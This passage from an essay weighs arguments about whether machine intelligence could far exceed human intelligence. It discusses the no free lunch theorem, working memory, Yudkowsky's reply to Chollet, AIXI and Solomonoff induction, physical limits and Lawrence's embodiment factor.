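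Towell first objects that a learner can be optimal only for some range of problems. The objection rests on the *no free lunch theorem*, according to which no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Our brains suit the problems our ancestors faced, so they should be less than optimal for problems on which evolution never tested them.

Chollet himself had used this theorem in 2017 to argue that no intelligence is really general. Yudkowsky answered him that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI, the AI research institute Yudkowsky helped to found, and his answer also works against Towell. Almost all of the "possible problems" in the theorem have no pattern, like predicting a fair coin. The real world is full of patterns, and a method can do well on a huge range of real problems by giving up a little performance on patternless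 ones that never come up. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that human intelligence is flat anywhere that matters.

Towell's second objection is better. A notebook gives you more storage, but you can still think about only around seven things at once. If a pattern involves 500 quantities together, you can write them all down and look at them seven at a time. But there are about 10¹⁵ groups of seven, and the pattern might not show up in any of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another, and people had failed for decades to predict it reliably.

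However, a mind with little working memory can still handle some patterns that depend on hundreds of things. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever an even number of 500 switches are on. You can't tell whether it will light up by looking at any seven switches, or even at 499. But if you know the rule, you can work it out by going through the switches one by one, remembering only whether the number on so far is odd or even. Guessing the rule is the hard part, and someone who could take in all 500 switches at once might have an advantage there.

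AlphaFold is also a program, and its chips do arithmetic on small groups of numbers at a time. It could be an example of better thinking or just of more memory. Chollet classifies working memory as hardware, while Towell treats it as part of thinking. Perhaps they disagree about little more than the label. If a larger working memory lets a mind find rules that no person would find in a lifetime, how we classify it matters very little.

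### How much room is there?

Aaronson's reasons for doubting that the brain is near any physical limit support different conclusions. The birth canal, the energy supply and the need to move around limit brain size, so removing these constraints would give us more neurons, which is another gain in resources. Only his other reason, that evolution was selecting for other things, suggests that better ways of thinking may exist. Number theory didn't help anyone survive on the savannah, so it would be surprising if evolution had happened to give us the best possible method for doing it.

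Pinker was not persuaded, and compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and super-strength, he argued, but no single physiology provides them all. We build aeroplanes and X-ray machines instead, each with its own technology. Aaronson answered that a person from a few centuries ago would think we had superpowers. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one device should play music, manage a calendar, order food and do hard calculations. Although each task was difficult, the sceptic would have been wrong to conclude that no single machine would do them all.

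This is a good reply to the claim that the idea makes no sense. It doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed ours, and Aaronson didn't claim to know.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that brains learn about 100,000 times as efficiently as machines, which seems to offer a way to measure the room for improvement. They also report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 100,000 to a million times as much effective computation as GPT-2, counting better algorithms as extra computation. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 answered questions fluently and knew more than any living person. If models learned as efficiently as brains, they might improve about as much as they did from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

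But this argument only shows that machines could catch up with us in efficiency. They would then surpass us by having more computation and more experience to learn from. Chollet could agree with every step, because such a machine would convert experience into skill no better than we do.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* doubts that the gap is even that large. It puts the computation of a human brain over thirty years at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, and notes that neural networks trained with that much already capture much of human intelligence, though not all. It also considers brain cells close to the limit of energy efficiency, but this has little bearing on whether better thinking is possible, because a brain can use energy efficiently and still reason badly.

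A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expects better software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before progress has to wait for new hardware. Another points out that arguments against a big lead for machines often also imply that people shouldn't be far ahead of chimpanzees. If brains are already efficient and intelligence grows smoothly with computation, that lead is hard to explain.

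Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet centres on the same comparison. Chollet had argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve all the great problems and run the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that people all have nearly the same model of brain, "one tiny little dot" in the range of possible minds. He supports this with genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes to work together, and half the population has each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would usually lose some of them. Natural selection can't build complicated machinery that way, so any complicated machinery we have must be in nearly everyone. Einstein can therefore have had at most a slightly better version of the standard brain.

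If there is something above human intelligence besides more speed and memory, the abilities of the best human are weak evidence of what the best possible mind could do. Similarly, it would be a mistake to infer that nobody can reach the moon because the smartest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets.

His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than any human player, although people had been refining the game for thousands of years. This shows that human players were far below the highest possible level of skill in Go. But according to its developer, DeepMind, the program played 4.9 million games in those three days, while a person who plays ten games a day for fifty years plays fewer than 200,000. As far as we can tell, AlphaGo Zero learned less from each game than a human does, so its success is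 poor evidence that anything could exceed humans on Chollet's ratio.

Another reason I would not put much weight on Go is that a program can practise by playing itself entirely on a computer, which is not possible in medicine.

### The best possible agent

Some predictors are more general than others, and Yudkowsky's reply ranks a few of them by what they can learn from a series of coin flips. The lowest is a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. It does perfectly if that happens to be the coin's bias, but it can't learn anything else. *Laplace's rule* ranks higher because it can learn any bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row it expects another with a chance of 5/6. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it learns only that a third of them are heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every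 flip.

*Solomonoff induction*, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is at the top of the scale of intelligence. It can learn any pattern a computer program could produce, and it needs less evidence when the program is short. For example, it would eventually predict a series of heads and tails that looks entirely random to people but was produced by a short program.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, adds decisions to this kind of prediction. In simplified form, it works like this:

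1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
3. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen.
4. It works out which plan would earn the most reward, on a weighted average over the remaining programs, and takes the first action in that plan. Then it repeats the process.

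Suppose three programs are left, with lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits, and a new observation rules out the shortest. The 12-bit program has 256 times the weight of the 20-bit one, so AIXI relies mostly on it but still takes the 20-bit one into account. If an experiment that sacrifices little reward could tell the two apart, and the result would affect later rewards, AIXI will run it without having to be programmed to be curious.

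We can also work out why this way of predicting makes so few mistakes. Suppose AIXI's predictor answers yes-or-no questions and always picks the answer with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits, and never loses it. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after K mistakes at most 2⁻ᴷ is left. All of that belongs to the true program, so the predictor makes no further mistakes. In a world with a 1,000-bit description, it therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the world lasts.

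Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the third step. AIXI must compute a program's prediction before discarding it, and some programs run for ever without producing an answer. Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computation, but the simplest ones search by brute force, so a thousandfold speed-up lets them consider programs only about ten bits longer.

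AIXI shows that the idea of a best possible learner makes sense, and that the top of the Legg–Hutter scale depends on method, regardless of speed. Hall also concluded from Solomonoff's work that, since there seems to be no barrier to ever better approximations, no theorem will stop machines at some fixed level, such as the human level.

Chollet thinks people are close to the optimum. According to Towell, that optimum is Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues build on the same ideal but treat it as the far end of a scale on which even a superintelligence would be well short of the top. They can't settle by calculation how far people are from the top, because nobody can compute the score of a person or of AIXI, the theoretical agent based on Solomonoff induction.

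It also doesn't show that the ideal is a good guide to real minds. AIXI stands outside the world it studies because no program in its list is as powerful as AIXI itself. It therefore can't consider its own workings or those of another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this.

Deutsch would reject the ideal altogether, because he denies that minds work by extrapolating from experience. He argues in *Creative Blocks* that if they did, someone who had only ever seen years beginning with 19 would expect the next one to begin with 19 too, even on the last day of 1999. His critics reply that this kind of extrapolation is very naive. Solomonoff induction also includes programs that count, and after enough years it would favour a short one that goes from 1999 to 2000. The critics seem to be right about this example, although they have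 no practical method for finding deep explanations the same way.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs. Suppose each AI stopped improving at about the human level, while effective computation kept growing tenfold a year. Ten years later, people could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today, more than the number of people alive. The copies would also be faster than we are and share what they learned. It is unclear how much near-identical copies would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from members who know different things.

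This argument relies only on speed, memory and copying, so Deutsch and Chollet could both accept it. Machines could far surpass us even if no way of thinking is better than ours.

One bottleneck that the same report discusses would leave machines in exactly that position. Alexander Lerchner, one of its contributors, suggests that AI systems trained on human writing may only be able to recombine human concepts, a limit he calls the *abstraction barrier*. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would arrive at general relativity. They may be right, but no one alive before Newton arrived at it either, so a fairer test would also give the model a few centuries of experiments.

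They also accept several limits that no intelligence could overcome:

- **Physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and there are limits on how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. These are very generous. Light crosses a data centre a kilometre wide in about three microseconds, while the fastest nerve signals take over a millisecond to cross a brain.
- **Time and materials.** Experiments on living things take as long as they take, and so does building a factory.
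- **Ignorance.** Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only twenty days, no matter who made it.
- **Complexity and logic.** Some problems take too long for any computer, and others have no general solution at all.

None of these limits is near the human level. They apply to humans too, and they restrict what intelligence can achieve more than how intelligent something can be. The limits from complexity are also weaker than they look, because they usually concern perfect answers to the hardest cases. A superintelligence couldn't prove that its chess was perfect, but imperfect chess programs have beaten the best human players for years. Genewein and colleagues add that often the only way to learn how good an approximate method can be is to find it and try it, so they don't think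 anyone can say today whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

### An advantage of having less

More speed and memory have looked like advantages so far, even if they aren't the whole of intelligence. But too much bandwidth could make a mind think worse, if Lawrence is right that people learned to think in abstractions because they communicate slowly.

Lawrence measures the bottleneck with an *embodiment factor*, the amount of processing a system does for each bit it communicates. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Zheng and Meister put human output at 10 bits per second, so a person does about 10¹⁴ operations per bit. Kimi K3 does 2×10¹¹ operations per token, and a token of English carries about four bits, so it does 5×10¹⁰ operations per bit. By this estimate, people do 2,000 times as much processing per bit as the model.

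The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more in either direction. The estimate for the model also depends on how people use the model. If it writes 2,000 tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, it does about as much processing per bit as a person.

Towell similarly claims that we form abstractions because our working memory can hold only about seven things. The experiments on small neural networks give these ideas some support, but networks with plenty of room to memorise also eventually learned a general rule, so limited capacity can't be the only cause of abstraction.

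Even if Lawrence is right, the disadvantage needn't be permanent. Engineers can give a machine a narrower channel or a smaller memory while it learns, then restore its full capacity afterwards. People have no way to widen their own channel or enlarge their own memory.
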